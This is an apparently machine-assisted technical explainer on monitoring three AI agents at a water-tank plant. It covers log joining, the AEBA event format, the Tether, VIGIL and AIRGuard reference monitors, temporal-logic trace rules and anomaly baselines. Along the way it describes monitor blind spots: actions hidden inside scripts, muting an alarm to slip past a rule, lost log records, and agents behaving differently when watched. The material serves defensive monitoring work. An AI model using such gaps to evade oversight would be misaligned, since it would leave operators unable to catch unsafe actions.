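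Clock errors matter when the order of events determines whether they are safe. Suppose the standby pump returns to service at 10:00 and the outlet pump shuts down at 10:02, which is a safe order. The maintenance system logs the return, and the SCADA system logs the shutdown. If the SCADA clock is three minutes slow, the shutdown appears at 09:59, and the trace shows a minute without any pump. If the clock is fast, it could hide a real gap. An hour's error wouldn't hide the combination at T-200, because all three conditions persist and they began days apart.

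Clock errors can also cause a monitor to attribute an action to the wrong agent. Suppose the SCADA clock is four minutes slow, so the 14:00:07 setpoint write appears at 13:56:07. If the alarm agent had made a call about the same tank at 13:56:04, a monitor matching by time and tank would attribute the write to the alarm agent. Comparing the new value as well would reveal the mistake, since the alarm agent never requested 88%. Accurate clocks are better than widening the matching window to 10 minutes, which raises the chance of including an unrelated setpoint write from 0.3% to about 15%.

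A missing identifier can make a dangerous state look safe. If the maintenance record contains only the words "standby pump", with no equipment number, the join returns two changes instead of three. The monitor would then use a start time of 2 minutes for the standby pump, when operators would need 20 minutes and have only 6. The monitor should treat the pump's status as unknown until someone has matched the record to the right equipment, and it should report how many records it couldn't match.

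### AEBA, a proposed format for agent events

The IT half of the trace would be easier to assemble if every agent platform logged actions in the same format. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes such a format. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. AEBA is not itself a standard, and the IETF's status page for the April version lists no publication stream. Sharif issued a revision in August 2026 that has the same mandatory fields and expires in February 2027.

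Each AEBA event must contain:

- the format version and a unique event number;
- the agent's identifier and that of its host runtime, the environment in which it runs;
- a timestamp in whole seconds;
- a sequence number that rises with each of the agent's events;
- a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the agent's previous event;
- an event type, a category such as "tool", "delegation" or "deployment", and a payload with the details.

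The agent or its host runtime signs the event. If someone deletes an event from the middle of the log, the sequence numbers have a gap and the next event's hash no longer matches. The chain can't reveal an action that was never recorded.

The format would only partly help at the tank. It has no mandatory field for the task, the delegating person or the equipment affected. The payload can hold all three, but each company would have to decide where to put them, and two vendors might choose differently. Sharif's example is a payment, and none of the named categories covers physical actions. A company would therefore have to log a setpoint change as an ordinary tool call or define its own event type in the "custom" category.

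The timing rules also suit IT better than OT. Sequence numbers show the order of one agent's events, but not the order of events across several agents. Sharif recommends rejecting events whose timestamps are more than 300 seconds off. That limit would accept records from the clock that was three minutes slow and reversed the two pump records. It would reject plant logs that arrive in a nightly batch, unless the company handles late events separately.

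Another weakness of the design described in *AEBA*, a post on the developer site dev.to, is that the agent process observes its own behaviour and signs the output. For closed agents, a sensor on the host computer does the observing. A signature shows who produced an event record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or true, so the company still needs a record from outside the agent.

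### How Tether infers an agent's real actions

The operating system can provide that outside record. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that work through a command line. A command such as "run plan.py" reveals almost nothing about its effects, because the script could read any file or contact any server, so the system observes what the command does as it runs.

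It runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system so it can discard any changes. Strace, a standard Linux tool, records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request and records its destination and, where it can read them, its contents.

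Tether then works out which process started which and what files each one read. From this it infers a sequence of simpler actions, such as "copy" or "upload". If a process reads a file and then sends data to a server, Tether treats the file as uploaded, even if the data is unrelated to the file. Tether saves the file changes and forwards the requests only if a policy allows the inferred actions.

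In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether carries the "sensitive" label from the inventory to the report and blocks the second upload. A drawback of this cautious inference is that a search command that opens every file counts as having read every secret on the machine.

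If the energy agent ran a script to change the setpoint, Tether could show that the script read the price file and contacted the scheduler. It might not show the value of 88%, because it currently decrypts web traffic only for servers that its developers simulated. It also can't follow data through a database in detail or trace a background process after the main command ends, though a policy can block both. Tether blocked every attack within its scope in its developers' tests, but those tests involved coding tasks and no industrial equipment.

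The trace would also stop at the agent's computer, so the scheduler's later command to the PLC would appear only in the OT records. Tether can discard a file change, but it cannot undo a tank overflow. At a plant, the useful part of the design is therefore the proxy, which holds a request before it leaves.

### Log volume, blind spots and storage

Sensor readings make up most of the data. One level sensor read every second produces 86,400 values a day, while the three agents made three relevant changes in a week. With the outlet pump stopped, the tank level rises 1% in 3 minutes, so one reading a minute would still capture each rise of a third of a percent and would cut the number of readings by a factor of 60. A fast-moving machine would need a reading every second. The agents' own logs can also be large. Sharif says, without giving a source, that agents generate events at 10 to 1,000 times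 the rate of human users, and a complex command can issue thousands of system calls.

Deleting old records is risky when a change they describe is still in force. The company can keep a small table listing the current value of every important setting, when it changed and which record proves it. The monitor can then still check the standby pump's status, however long the inspection takes.

Some agents run where the company can't install anything, such as a software vendor's cloud. Errico suggests that vendors let customers check each action before it runs. If the vendor doesn't allow this, the company can still record actions in those of its own systems that the agent calls. For the tank, this means logging every change that the maintenance system, the SCADA system and the scheduler accept, whichever agent or person sent it. That record would lack the agent's reasons and possibly its name.

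A parent agent might create a sub-agent that makes one call and disappears within seconds. In AEBA, the sub-agent's first event has no predecessor, so if that event goes missing, the sub-agent's own chain shows no gap. Sharif also requires a signed delegation event from the parent, which the monitor can use to check that every sub-agent left at least one record of its own. The company should never reuse a sub-agent's identifier, or two unrelated jobs will merge in the trace.

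Agents must not be able to alter the logs. The alarm agent can change part of the SCADA configuration, but its permission shouldn't extend to the logging settings. CISA recommends pushing recordings of privileged sessions out of the OT network with no control path back in. A data diode, which physically limits data to one direction, can enforce this. Errico recommends an append-only log with a chain of hashes, so that any later edit breaks the chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that neither the agents nor the log's administrators can change.

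## Writing rules that judge a whole sequence of actions

Once the company has joined its records, software can check them against a trace rule, a written condition that applies to the whole trace instead of a single action. For the tank, one rule could be that the standby pump must never be out of service while the alarm limit and the setpoint are both high. None of the three agents' requests breaks this rule by itself.

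The company can run the rule over its logs and raise an alarm when the trace breaks it. It can also check each action before it happens and stop any that would break the rule. Software that does this is a reference monitor, a trusted component that every relevant action must pass through. If the company added a rule checker to the broker that relays agents' commands to the plant, the broker would become a reference monitor, but only for those commands. The company would still need to check its logs for events that don't pass through the broker, such as an operator changing the alarm limit at the SCADA screen or the standby pump breaking down.

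Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), evaluates each request separately, which makes its policies easy to audit. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS has since released Dogwood, which adds conditions on earlier actions. These conditions let a company require approval before an action or keep a running total under a limit.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping actions

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that watches a run and can stop it enforces only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", which computer scientists call safety properties. A run breaks such a rule at a definite moment, and the monitor can stop the run just before then. The tank rule is a safety property because the trace would break it at a definite moment, on Friday at 14:00, when the setpoint rises to 88%.

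The rule "somebody eventually returns the standby pump to service" is not a safety property. However long the pump has been out, somebody may still return it later, so a monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, as in "the standby pump is never out of service for more than seven days". But this rule is broken by time passing, which a monitor cannot block. The monitor can only alert the maintenance team or refuse other changes to the tank until the pump is back.

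*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts. If a rule requires a later step, VIGIL waits until the run ends and then checks whether the step happened. This delay matters more at a plant than in office software, because a water tank runs for years while a coding task ends within minutes or hours. VIGIL can also require the step within a set number of events, but not within a set time. If three relevant events occur each week, a limit of ten events would give the maintenance team more than three weeks to complete the step.

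A monitor that follows one run also can't enforce a rule that compares several runs, as Sistla and colleagues acknowledge for Tether. One such rule is that the energy agent must behave the same whether or not the monitor is on. To check it, the company would have to run the agent under both conditions and compare the results.

### Three ways to write a rule for the tank

The simplest kind of rule is a state condition, which forbids certain values from occurring together. An engineer at the water company might write that the tank's standby pump must never be out of service while its alarm limit is above 95% and its setpoint is above 80%. Friday's alarm limit of 98% and setpoint of 88% would break this rule.

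The round numbers are a poor choice, though. Suppose the agents can set the alarm limit anywhere from 90% to 98% and the setpoint from 75% to 88%, in whole percentage points. With the standby pump either in or out of service, the tank has 252 possible states. In 25 of them, operators might have less time than they need to prevent an overflow. The engineer's rule misses 10 of those 25. For example, it permits an alarm limit of 94% with a setpoint of 88%, which leaves 18 minutes when the technician needs 20. It also forbids 9 harmless states, such as a limit of 98% with a setpoint of 82%, which leaves 24 minutes. The thresholds from the hazard analysis, 93% and 83%, forbid all 25 and no others.

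A program can check 252 states in an instant. Larger systems have too many states to list, so Sistla and colleagues use mathematical proofs instead. They proved that no sequence of actions their policy permits, however long, can break any of seven conditions, including that secret data never reaches the agent. A water company could use the same approach to test its rules before relying on them.

**Ordering conditions.** State conditions don't work when the danger depends on something that left no setting behind. Suppose the outlet pump is due for inspection, and the engineers want the standby pump to pass a test run before it takes over. The maintenance system shows the standby pump as "in service" whether or not anyone has tested it. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, can express the requirement:

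□(OutletOut → ◇⁻ StandbyTested)

The square means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with a minus sign means "at some earlier point". The full formula means that whenever the outlet pump goes out of service, the standby pump has passed a test run at some earlier point.

This formula contains a mistake that is easy to overlook. A test run from last year satisfies it, even if a fitter has since dismantled the pump. The engineers need the operator S, for "since":

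□(OutletOut → (¬StandbyOut S StandbyTested))

The sign ¬ means "not". The rule now requires that, whenever the outlet pump goes out of service, the standby pump has passed a test run and has not gone out of service since. Li and colleagues supply six ready-made patterns for such rules, so users rarely have to write formulas. One forbids an action after a trigger until some other event has cleared it. Their language also has variables that tie two events to the same object. With several pumps on site, the company would use such a variable to require that the pump taking over is the one that was tested.

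**Running totals.** A monitor can also give each risky change a number of points and act when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the company assigns 40 points for having a standby pump out of service, 5 for each percentage point the alarm limit is above 90%, and 3 for each percentage point the setpoint is above 75%. Friday's state scores 40 + 40 + 39 = 119. Any two of these changes score at most 80, so only all three together reach a threshold of 100. The points for a change should stay in the total until somebody reverses it.

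A points total works well for changes that build up slowly, because eight small moves of the alarm limit score as much as one large one. It can also count changes that nobody has linked to a particular combination, for example by adding 20 points for any sensor out of service. But someone has to judge how many points each change gets, and adding them up only approximates how the conditions interact.

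| Rule | Dangerous states forbidden (of 25) | Harmless states forbidden (of 227) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm above 95%, setpoint above 80%, standby out | 15 | 9 |
| Alarm above 93%, setpoint above 83%, standby out | 25 | 0 |
| Points total of 100 or more | 16 | 2 |
| Points total of 87 or more | 25 | 19 |

Lowering the points limit to 87 catches every dangerous state but also forbids 19 harmless ones. When engineers can calculate the danger, as they can here, a state condition is better. A points total is more useful as a second check, for changes whose combined effect nobody has calculated.

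### How the monitor decides on one request

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, set out the cycle that a reference monitor repeats for each action. On Friday at 14:00, the energy agent asks the scheduler to raise the setpoint from 75% to 88%, and the cycle runs as follows:

1. The broker holds the request, so the PLC keeps its setpoint of 75%.
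2. The monitor looks up the current state: standby pump out, alarm limit 98%, setpoint 75%. It then works out the state that would follow, which is the same except for a setpoint of 88%.
3. The monitor compares this projected state with every rule. The state condition forbids it.
4. The monitor refuses the request, leaves its record of the tank unchanged, and tells the agent which rule applied. If no rule had forbidden the new state, the broker would have sent the command and the monitor would have recorded 88%.

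The agent can use the explanation to make a better request. A setpoint of 83% would leave operators 21 minutes, so the monitor would allow it.

The second step is harder for some actions than for others. The result of writing a new setpoint is easy to predict. Predicting the result of a maintenance calendar entry requires knowing that the SCADA system will import the entry overnight and which alarms that will mute. Tether's trial runs make such predictions unnecessary for files, but a plant has no equivalent.

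The monitor also has to handle requests one at a time. Suppose the alarm limit is already 98%, and two requests arrive in the same second, one to withdraw the standby pump and the other to raise the setpoint. If the monitor checks both against the old state, each is harmless by itself, so the monitor allows both, and together they create the state that the rule forbids.

Finally, the monitor refuses whichever action comes last, even when it would be better to change an earlier one. If the energy agent had acted on Monday and the maintenance agent on Friday, the monitor would have refused to let the maintenance agent release the standby pump for an inspection that was due. It would be better to lower the setpoint first. The company can have the refusal message list the earlier changes and who can reverse them.

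### Results from VIGIL, Tether and AIRGuard

VIGIL's main test used 152 recorded agent runs. People had labelled 72 of them as breaking a skill's written rules and 80 as harmless. For each run, VIGIL converts the tool calls into a standard list of events with named arguments. A language model drafts formal rules from the skill's documentation, using only terms that occur in the run. Then a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true, checks the events against the rules and identifies the event at fault.

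VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 violations (95.8% recall) and flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs, so its precision was 89.6%. Two older systems, AgentSpec and Progent, which judge one pending action at a time, caught only 34 and 40 of the violations. A language model that read the whole run caught 48. The gap between VIGIL and the two older systems is good evidence that judging the whole run helps when a violation spans several steps.

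The absolute figures are less reliable. Li and colleagues left out any case in which they couldn't identify the violation from the trace, which favours a system that reads the trace. Nearly half the runs contained violations, but in a plant where violations are rare, most alarms would be false if the system flagged 10% of harmless runs. With only 80 harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for that 10% is about 4% to 19%.

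VIGIL missed a case in which an agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. Both steps happened inside the script, so the trace contained neither. In one false alarm, VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event because the language model had turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about all calendar changes. Recall fell to 63.9% when the researchers withheld the arguments of each call.

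Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, replacing outside programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations. They don't report how many violations VIGIL missed, so the study gives little evidence about recall. In one confirmed case, which resembles the tank example, an agent built a program with a memory-checking tool and then tested it under a memory limit that can make the test worthless. Each skill gave sound instructions for its own step, but none included the rule linking the steps.

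Tether's results look stronger. It blocked all 344 attacks in two sets of coding-agent runs, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs it blocked, was 2.3% in one set and 5.0% in the other. Auto Mode, a language-model-based monitor for Anthropic's coding agent, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. When Sistla and colleagues gave Auto Mode Tether's policy as input, its false-positive rate fell to 3.5%, but it also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

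Tether's 100% applies only to runs in which it could follow every action. Of the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% in one set and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted change to a file was malicious, which rules about data flows can't provide. Many of the rest used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but can't examine in detail. The researchers also refined their policy on the benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so the false-positive rates could be higher on unfamiliar work.

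*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on each action with a ledger of earlier ones. Each entry records the action, the authority behind it, its estimated risk, the decision and the observed effect. AIRGuard uses the ledger to update a cumulative risk, and it responds more strictly when the sequence matches a known pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network. It can block an action, isolate it, inspect a script or ask the user. The paper has no formula for the cumulative risk, so an engineer who wants a running total for a plant would have to design one.

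AIRGuard reduced the success rate of a set of 91 attacks on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. In a second set of tasks, however, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76% of harmless tasks with AIRGuard, compared with 94% without it. Qin and colleagues did not test the system with the ledger switched off, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from remembering earlier actions.

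Tether, AIRGuard and Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method have been tested only on software tasks. VIGIL's main results also come from software tasks, including one that processes dashcam video for self-driving cars but doesn't control a vehicle. Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 546 cases with simulated household robots, where it caught 94.4% of violations. But most of those violations were visible in a single action, and AgentSpec did almost as well. None of the four papers reports a test on a PLC, a SCADA system or a real machine.

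VIGIL would be fast enough for the tank. It took 4.38 seconds per run on average, but 4.05 of those were for the language model to draft the rules, which a company could have it do in advance. The check itself took about a quarter of a second, which is negligible for a setpoint change but might be too slow for a robotic arm.

### Rules that depend on uncertain facts

The rules so far assume that the monitor has full information about the state of the plant. Suppose a maintenance record lists only "standby pump", and the company estimates a 30% chance that this refers to this tank's pump. The SCADA configuration log has also failed, and there is a 20% chance that someone has raised the alarm limit above 93%. The energy agent requests a setpoint of 88%, which is dangerous only if the record refers to this tank's pump and the alarm limit has been raised above 93%.

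A monitor that rounds each probability to yes or no would treat both events as false and allow the request. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 6% risk, which is correct only if the events are independent. They may not be, because one contractor might have withdrawn the pump and raised the limit during the same visit. In the worst case, the limit is high only when the pump is also out, and the risk is 20%. If the company refuses any request with a risk above 10%, it would allow this one if it assumed independence and refuse it if it assumed the worst case.

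Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this worst case. In their example, an agent removes confidential details from one file, merges it with another and sends the result to an outside company. The risk of a leak is 27.2% if independence is assumed, but could be as high as 30.0% without that assumption. A monitor that blocks actions once the risk reaches 30% would allow the transfer under the first calculation and block it under the second.

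In tests on shell commands, their method blocked every run whose worst-case risk was above the limit. A yes-or-no monitor blocked between 70% and 94% of them, depending on the limit. But the researchers generated the probabilities at random and calculated the correct answers with an exact version of the same method. The test therefore shows that their faster approximation is accurate. It doesn't show whether an engineer could supply realistic probabilities for a plant, which is probably the harder problem.

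The method also becomes less useful as a run gets longer. Each uncertain step adds to the calculated worst-case risk, which can approach 100% on long runs even if every step is nearly certain. A plant's trace can last for months, so such a monitor would eventually refuse almost everything. In the tank example, sending a technician to look at the pump would establish its actual state, often with less effort than refining the calculation.

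### What written rules miss and what they cost to maintain

The main advantage of a written rule is that people can check its reasons. If the monitor refuses Friday's request, an operator can read that the standby pump is out, the alarm limit is 98% and the new setpoint would be 88%, and confirm each fact within minutes. An engineer can object to the 93% threshold and show the arithmetic. A language model used as a monitor can also give reasons, but Sistla and colleagues found that Auto Mode could reach different verdicts on the same run.

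A rule covers only the sequences its writers anticipated. Suppose an entry in the maintenance calendar could mute this tank's high-level alarm, as it can at the company's smaller tank. An agent could then leave the alarm limit at 90% and mute the alarm instead. With the standby pump out and the setpoint at 88%, operators would have 6 minutes to respond, as they did on Friday, but the rule would permit the sequence because the limit hasn't moved. Engineers can broaden the rule by using the safety constraint from the hazard analysis, which compares the time operators have with the time they need. The monitor would still have to track every setting that affects either time.

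Rules also go out of date. If the company raises the inflow from 200 to 300 m³ an hour, the tank gains 1% every 2 minutes instead of every 3. The correct thresholds fall to the tank's original settings, 90% for the alarm and 75% for the setpoint. A monitor that still used 93% and 83% would permit a state with only 14 minutes' warning, and nothing in its log would look wrong. Whenever the plant changes, someone therefore has to repeat the hazard analysis and review the rules based on it.

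This can take a lot of work. The policy for Tether's tests has 24 rules, plus separate lists of permitted files and servers for different tasks. Sistla and colleagues point out that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took around five years to develop. The tank needs far fewer rules than an operating system, but a company with 200 tanks would have to maintain thresholds for each one. Calculating them from a table of volumes, flows and response times would be more reliable than typing them by hand.

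VIGIL treats its trace as complete, so it assumes that anything without a record did not happen. The effect of a missing record therefore depends on the rule. Under the ordering rule, losing the record of the test run makes the monitor refuse a harmless action, and somebody will complain and correct the log. Under the state condition, the monitor allows a dangerous action without anyone noticing if the record of the standby pump's withdrawal is lost. For conditions like this, the company should require positive evidence of safety. For example, the monitor should count the standby pump as available only if it has recently received a signal from the pump.

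The idea that permitted commands can form a harmful sequence is older than AI agents. Marco Caselli, Emmanuele Zambon and Frank Kargl made this argument about industrial networks in *Sequence-aware Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2015). Their system learned from network traffic how likely each message was to follow another, then looked for sequences that departed from the normal pattern. They tested it on traffic from a real water treatment plant, which is closer to the tank than anything in the four recent papers.

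Because their system learned its sequences, engineers did not have to list the dangerous ones beforehand, and it could react to combinations they had not imagined. But an alarm meant only that a sequence was unusual, and an operator still had to work out whether it was harmful. The system also monitored only network traffic. In the tank example, the maintenance agent's change never appears in that traffic, and Friday's setpoint command looks like any other. Detecting that combination by learning instead of by rule would require a model trained on the joined IT and OT records.

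## Building a baseline of normal behaviour and measuring deviation

Trace rules cover only the combinations that somebody has written down. A monitor can instead learn a baseline of normal behaviour from past records and raise an alarm when behaviour deviates from it, as Caselli, Zambon and Kargl's system did with network messages. The deviation score measures how far current behaviour is from the baseline. Companies already monitor employees this way, mainly to find insiders who steal data, and the security industry calls this practice user and entity behaviour analytics.

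An engineer building a baseline has to choose whose behaviour to learn, which features to record, how long to learn and how to calculate the deviation score.

### Whose behaviour to learn

The obvious choice is one baseline per agent. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector that does this for a company's staff, jobs and machines, using 16 kinds of baseline. It raises an alert when an entity does something for the first time, such as a job contacting a new outside address, or when a volume is far from its average. It links events over time for one entity, but not across entities. This design suits detecting an agent that an outsider has taken over, because that agent's behaviour would probably change. It would miss the combination at tank T-200, where each of the three agents made one ordinary change.

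A baseline can also describe a role. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, simulates a healthcare company with separate averages for each of 60 job titles. A compliance analyst there receives 40 emails a day on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 10. The water company could build a role baseline by pooling the records of the energy agents at all its tanks. The pooled baseline would draw on more data, but an agent that differs from the others for a good reason would keep raising alarms.

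Using a separate baseline for each type of task removes some harmless variation. An energy agent behaves differently when it plans pumping than when it writes a monthly report, so a single baseline for both would be too loose for either. Per-task baselines rely on the task identifiers in the trace.

A per-asset baseline describes everything that anyone did to one piece of equipment. Of these baselines, only this one would contain all three changes at T-200, and it depends on the equipment table that joins the three logs. However, it has little data, because the agents make only about three changes to the tank each week. A company that can maintain two kinds of baseline should probably keep one per asset to look for combinations of changes and one per agent to detect when an agent's behaviour changes.

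### Which features to record

A feature is a measured property of behaviour. For the energy agent, the company might use these:

| Feature | Example | What a departure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Setpoint changes per shift | The agent is stuck in a loop |
| Timing | Hour of each change | Someone else is using the agent's account |
| Target | Which tanks it changes | The agent has confused two tanks |
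| Order | Whether it reads the level before it writes a setpoint | It is acting on old data |
| Value | Size of each change | It has misread a price |
| Crossing from IT to OT | Setpoint writes that follow the reading of an email | The email contained hidden instructions |

Only a joined trace can supply the last feature.

The choice of features can matter more than the choice of model. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors on sessions of agents that used calendars, files, databases and web search. It measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, reached about 0.64 regardless of the model. Detectors that also used the content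 of the arguments and responses exceeded 0.89. Fairly simple decision-tree models did best, at 0.975, ahead of the neural networks.

The attacks in Zavrak's main dataset altered the content of calls, so content was bound to help detect them. The detectors were also trained on labelled attacks, which a plant is unlikely to have. Still, the result is another reason to log the new value of each setpoint at the tank.

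The period each record covers also matters. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) summarises each login session in 35 features, because totals for a whole day or week can hide small changes. The three changes at T-200 fall in separate sessions, so the asset's record should also include the settings still in force.

### How long to learn

Published designs build baselines from weeks or months of behaviour. *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (2026) describes a monitor for a university's information system that learns each user's habits over 30 days. In the AEBA proposal, Sharif recommends one baseline covering the last 24 hours, which reacts quickly, and another covering 90 days. The monitor must compare each agent's behaviour with both.

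At a plant, the number of relevant events in a baseline is a better guide to whether it is long enough than the number of days it covers. The maintenance agent changes something at T-200 about once a week, so 90 days contain about 13 examples. Suppose a legitimate action occurs in one week out of 20. It has a 51% chance of being absent from a 13-week record (0.95¹³), so the monitor has about an even chance of treating it as new when it next occurs. With a year of records, the chance that the action is absent falls to 7%.

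The company can also plot how many new patterns appear as the record grows, and stop recording when the curve flattens. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) did this for sendmail, a program that delivers email. Virtually no new patterns appeared after about 3,000 system calls. They composed 112 test messages that exercised the program's normal functions, rather than waiting for real mail to cover every case. An operator could similarly run an agent through a year's worth of tasks on a test copy of the plant, but this only works if the test tasks resemble the real ones.

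### Simple scores

For a single count, the usual score is z, the distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the current value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. If the energy agent averages four setpoint changes a shift with a standard deviation of two, a shift with eight changes has z = 2.

When the university monitor checks several features, its score is the share that fall outside the user's profile, so one new feature out of five gives 0.2. This is easy to explain, but every feature counts equally, so a session at an unusual hour would score the same as an agent's first write to a controller. Sharif's proposal combines an agent's event rate, mix of actions, choice of tools and similarity to its peers into a score between 0 and 1. Each implementer chooses the weights, so two monitors that follow the proposal could give the same event different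 scores. Implementers must disclose their weights to the companies that receive the alerts.

These scores barely reflect the order of actions or small, persistent deviations, so engineers use more elaborate methods.

### Matching short sequences

Forrest and colleagues' method checks whether actions occur in a familiar order. For each action in normal runs, the monitor lists which actions came from one to k steps later, and at what distance. It then checks every such pair in a new run against the list. A run of L actions has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, and its score is the share of them that are missing from the list.

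Suppose the energy agent always reads the price, reads the level, reads the demand forecast, writes the setpoint and confirms the level. With k = 2, the five actions form seven pairs. One day it reads an email instead of the level. The pairs price–email, email–forecast and email–setpoint are new, so the score is 3 out of 7, or 43%.

The results on sendmail were encouraging for such a simple method. The normal database had only about 1,500 entries. With sequences of length 6, between about 5% and 32% of the sequences from other programs were abnormal, so the method easily distinguished sendmail from other programs. An attack that misused a command-line option produced 4.1% abnormal sequences, but an attack on an old mail alias called "decode" produced only 0.3%. A harmless forwarding loop, in which two mailboxes accidentally send the same message back and forth, produced 1.8%. Any threshold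 low enough to catch the decode attack would also have flagged the loop.

The method ignores the arguments of each call, so it would treat setpoints of 76% and 88% as the same action. It also relies on calls following a stable order. Forrest and colleagues expected this because a program's code is mostly static, but an AI agent may choose a different order each time it does the same job.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) deals with this by learning which parts of the order are fixed. In its example, an agent at a clinic must look up a patient's symptoms before it recommends a department. If the patient needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the agent may recommend them in either order. TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels and allows tools on the same level to run in any order. It also checks content, such as whether the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat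 department. All the information comes from tool calls at a gateway, so the broker at the water company could supply it.

TraceAegis achieved F1 scores of 0.93 in a healthcare scenario and 0.96 in a purchasing scenario, each tested with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. TraceAegis also detected attacks by a technology company's internal testers. The tests included no industrial equipment, and in both scenarios each anomaly occurred entirely within one agent's run.

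### Scoring a sequence with a Markov chain

Short-sequence matching treats a transition as either known or unknown. A Markov chain also uses how often each transition occurs, an extension that Forrest and colleagues suggested. From past records, the monitor estimates the probability P(b | a) that action b comes next after action a. The score of a sequence is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

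score = −Σ ln P(next action | present action)

Two steps with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 score 3.9 + 3.0 = 6.9, while two steps with a probability of 0.4 each score 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Taking the negative natural logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so an engineer can see how much each step contributed.

A transition that never occurred during learning has an estimated probability of zero, which makes its score infinite. The usual remedy is to add one to every count. If the agent has read the price 100 times and five different actions could follow, an action that never did gets a probability of 1/105 and a score of 4.7.

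Long sequences also score highly because they are long. For example, 20 common steps, each with a probability of 0.4, have a total score of 18.3. Dividing by the number of steps corrects this, but it can hide a single rare step. If one of the 20 steps has a probability of 0.02, the average rises only from 0.92 to 1.07. Scoring overlapping windows of three or four steps avoids both problems.

A basic Markov chain assumes that the next action depends only on the present one. This may be wrong for an agent, whose decision to write a setpoint can depend on a price it read five steps earlier. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses Markov chains for a different purpose, to estimate how reliably agents finish their tasks, and checks whether the chain fits the recorded runs. A monitoring team should run the same check before trusting the scores.

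### Isolation forests and autoencoders

The next two methods compare whole records, such as one row of features for each shift, and can pick up unusual combinations of values.

An isolation forest is a set of decision trees. Each tree picks a feature and a cut-off at random, splits the records, and repeats this until each record is alone. An unusual record usually takes few splits to isolate. A record's score is 2^(−h/c), where h is its average number of splits across the trees and c is the number expected for a typical record. For trees built on 256 records, c is about 10.2, so a record that averages four splits scores 0.76 and one that averages 10.2 scores 0.5.

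An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. It trains on normal records, so it rebuilds similar records well and others badly. The deviation score is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt features. If a record of three scaled features is (1, 0, 3) and the network returns (1, 0, 1), the error is 4. All of the error comes from the third feature, so the operator can start by investigating that one.

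Some autoencoders process actions in order. *LAC* (Paul and Mishra, 2020) trained one on the daily activities of individual employees and another on groups whose members have similar routines. Order may not always help. In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), neural networks beat an isolation forest, but the network designed for sequences did no better than the plain one. Since decision trees performed best in Zavrak's tests, the model is probably the least important choice for a company starting out. An isolation forest is quick to train and a reasonable default.

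For T-200, a useful record would contain the standby pump's status, the alarm limit and the setpoint. If the history includes every pair of changes but never all three together, either method could flag Friday's state as unusual without a rule written for it. This is the best argument for learned baselines in this setting.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum detects deviations that are too small to notice individually but keep recurring in the same direction. Its formula is:

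S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the deviation in the present period, and k is an allowance, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The sum never falls below zero, which means that a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. Suppose the energy agent raises the setpoint somewhat more often than usual for four shifts. With k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 4, the sum develops as follows:

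| Shift | Deviation z | Calculation | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 + 1 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 + 2 − 0.5 | 4.0 |

The alarm sounds on the fourth shift, although no single deviation exceeds 2. A monitor that reacted only to values above 3 would not have raised one. The company runs a second sum with −z in place of z to catch falls as well as rises.

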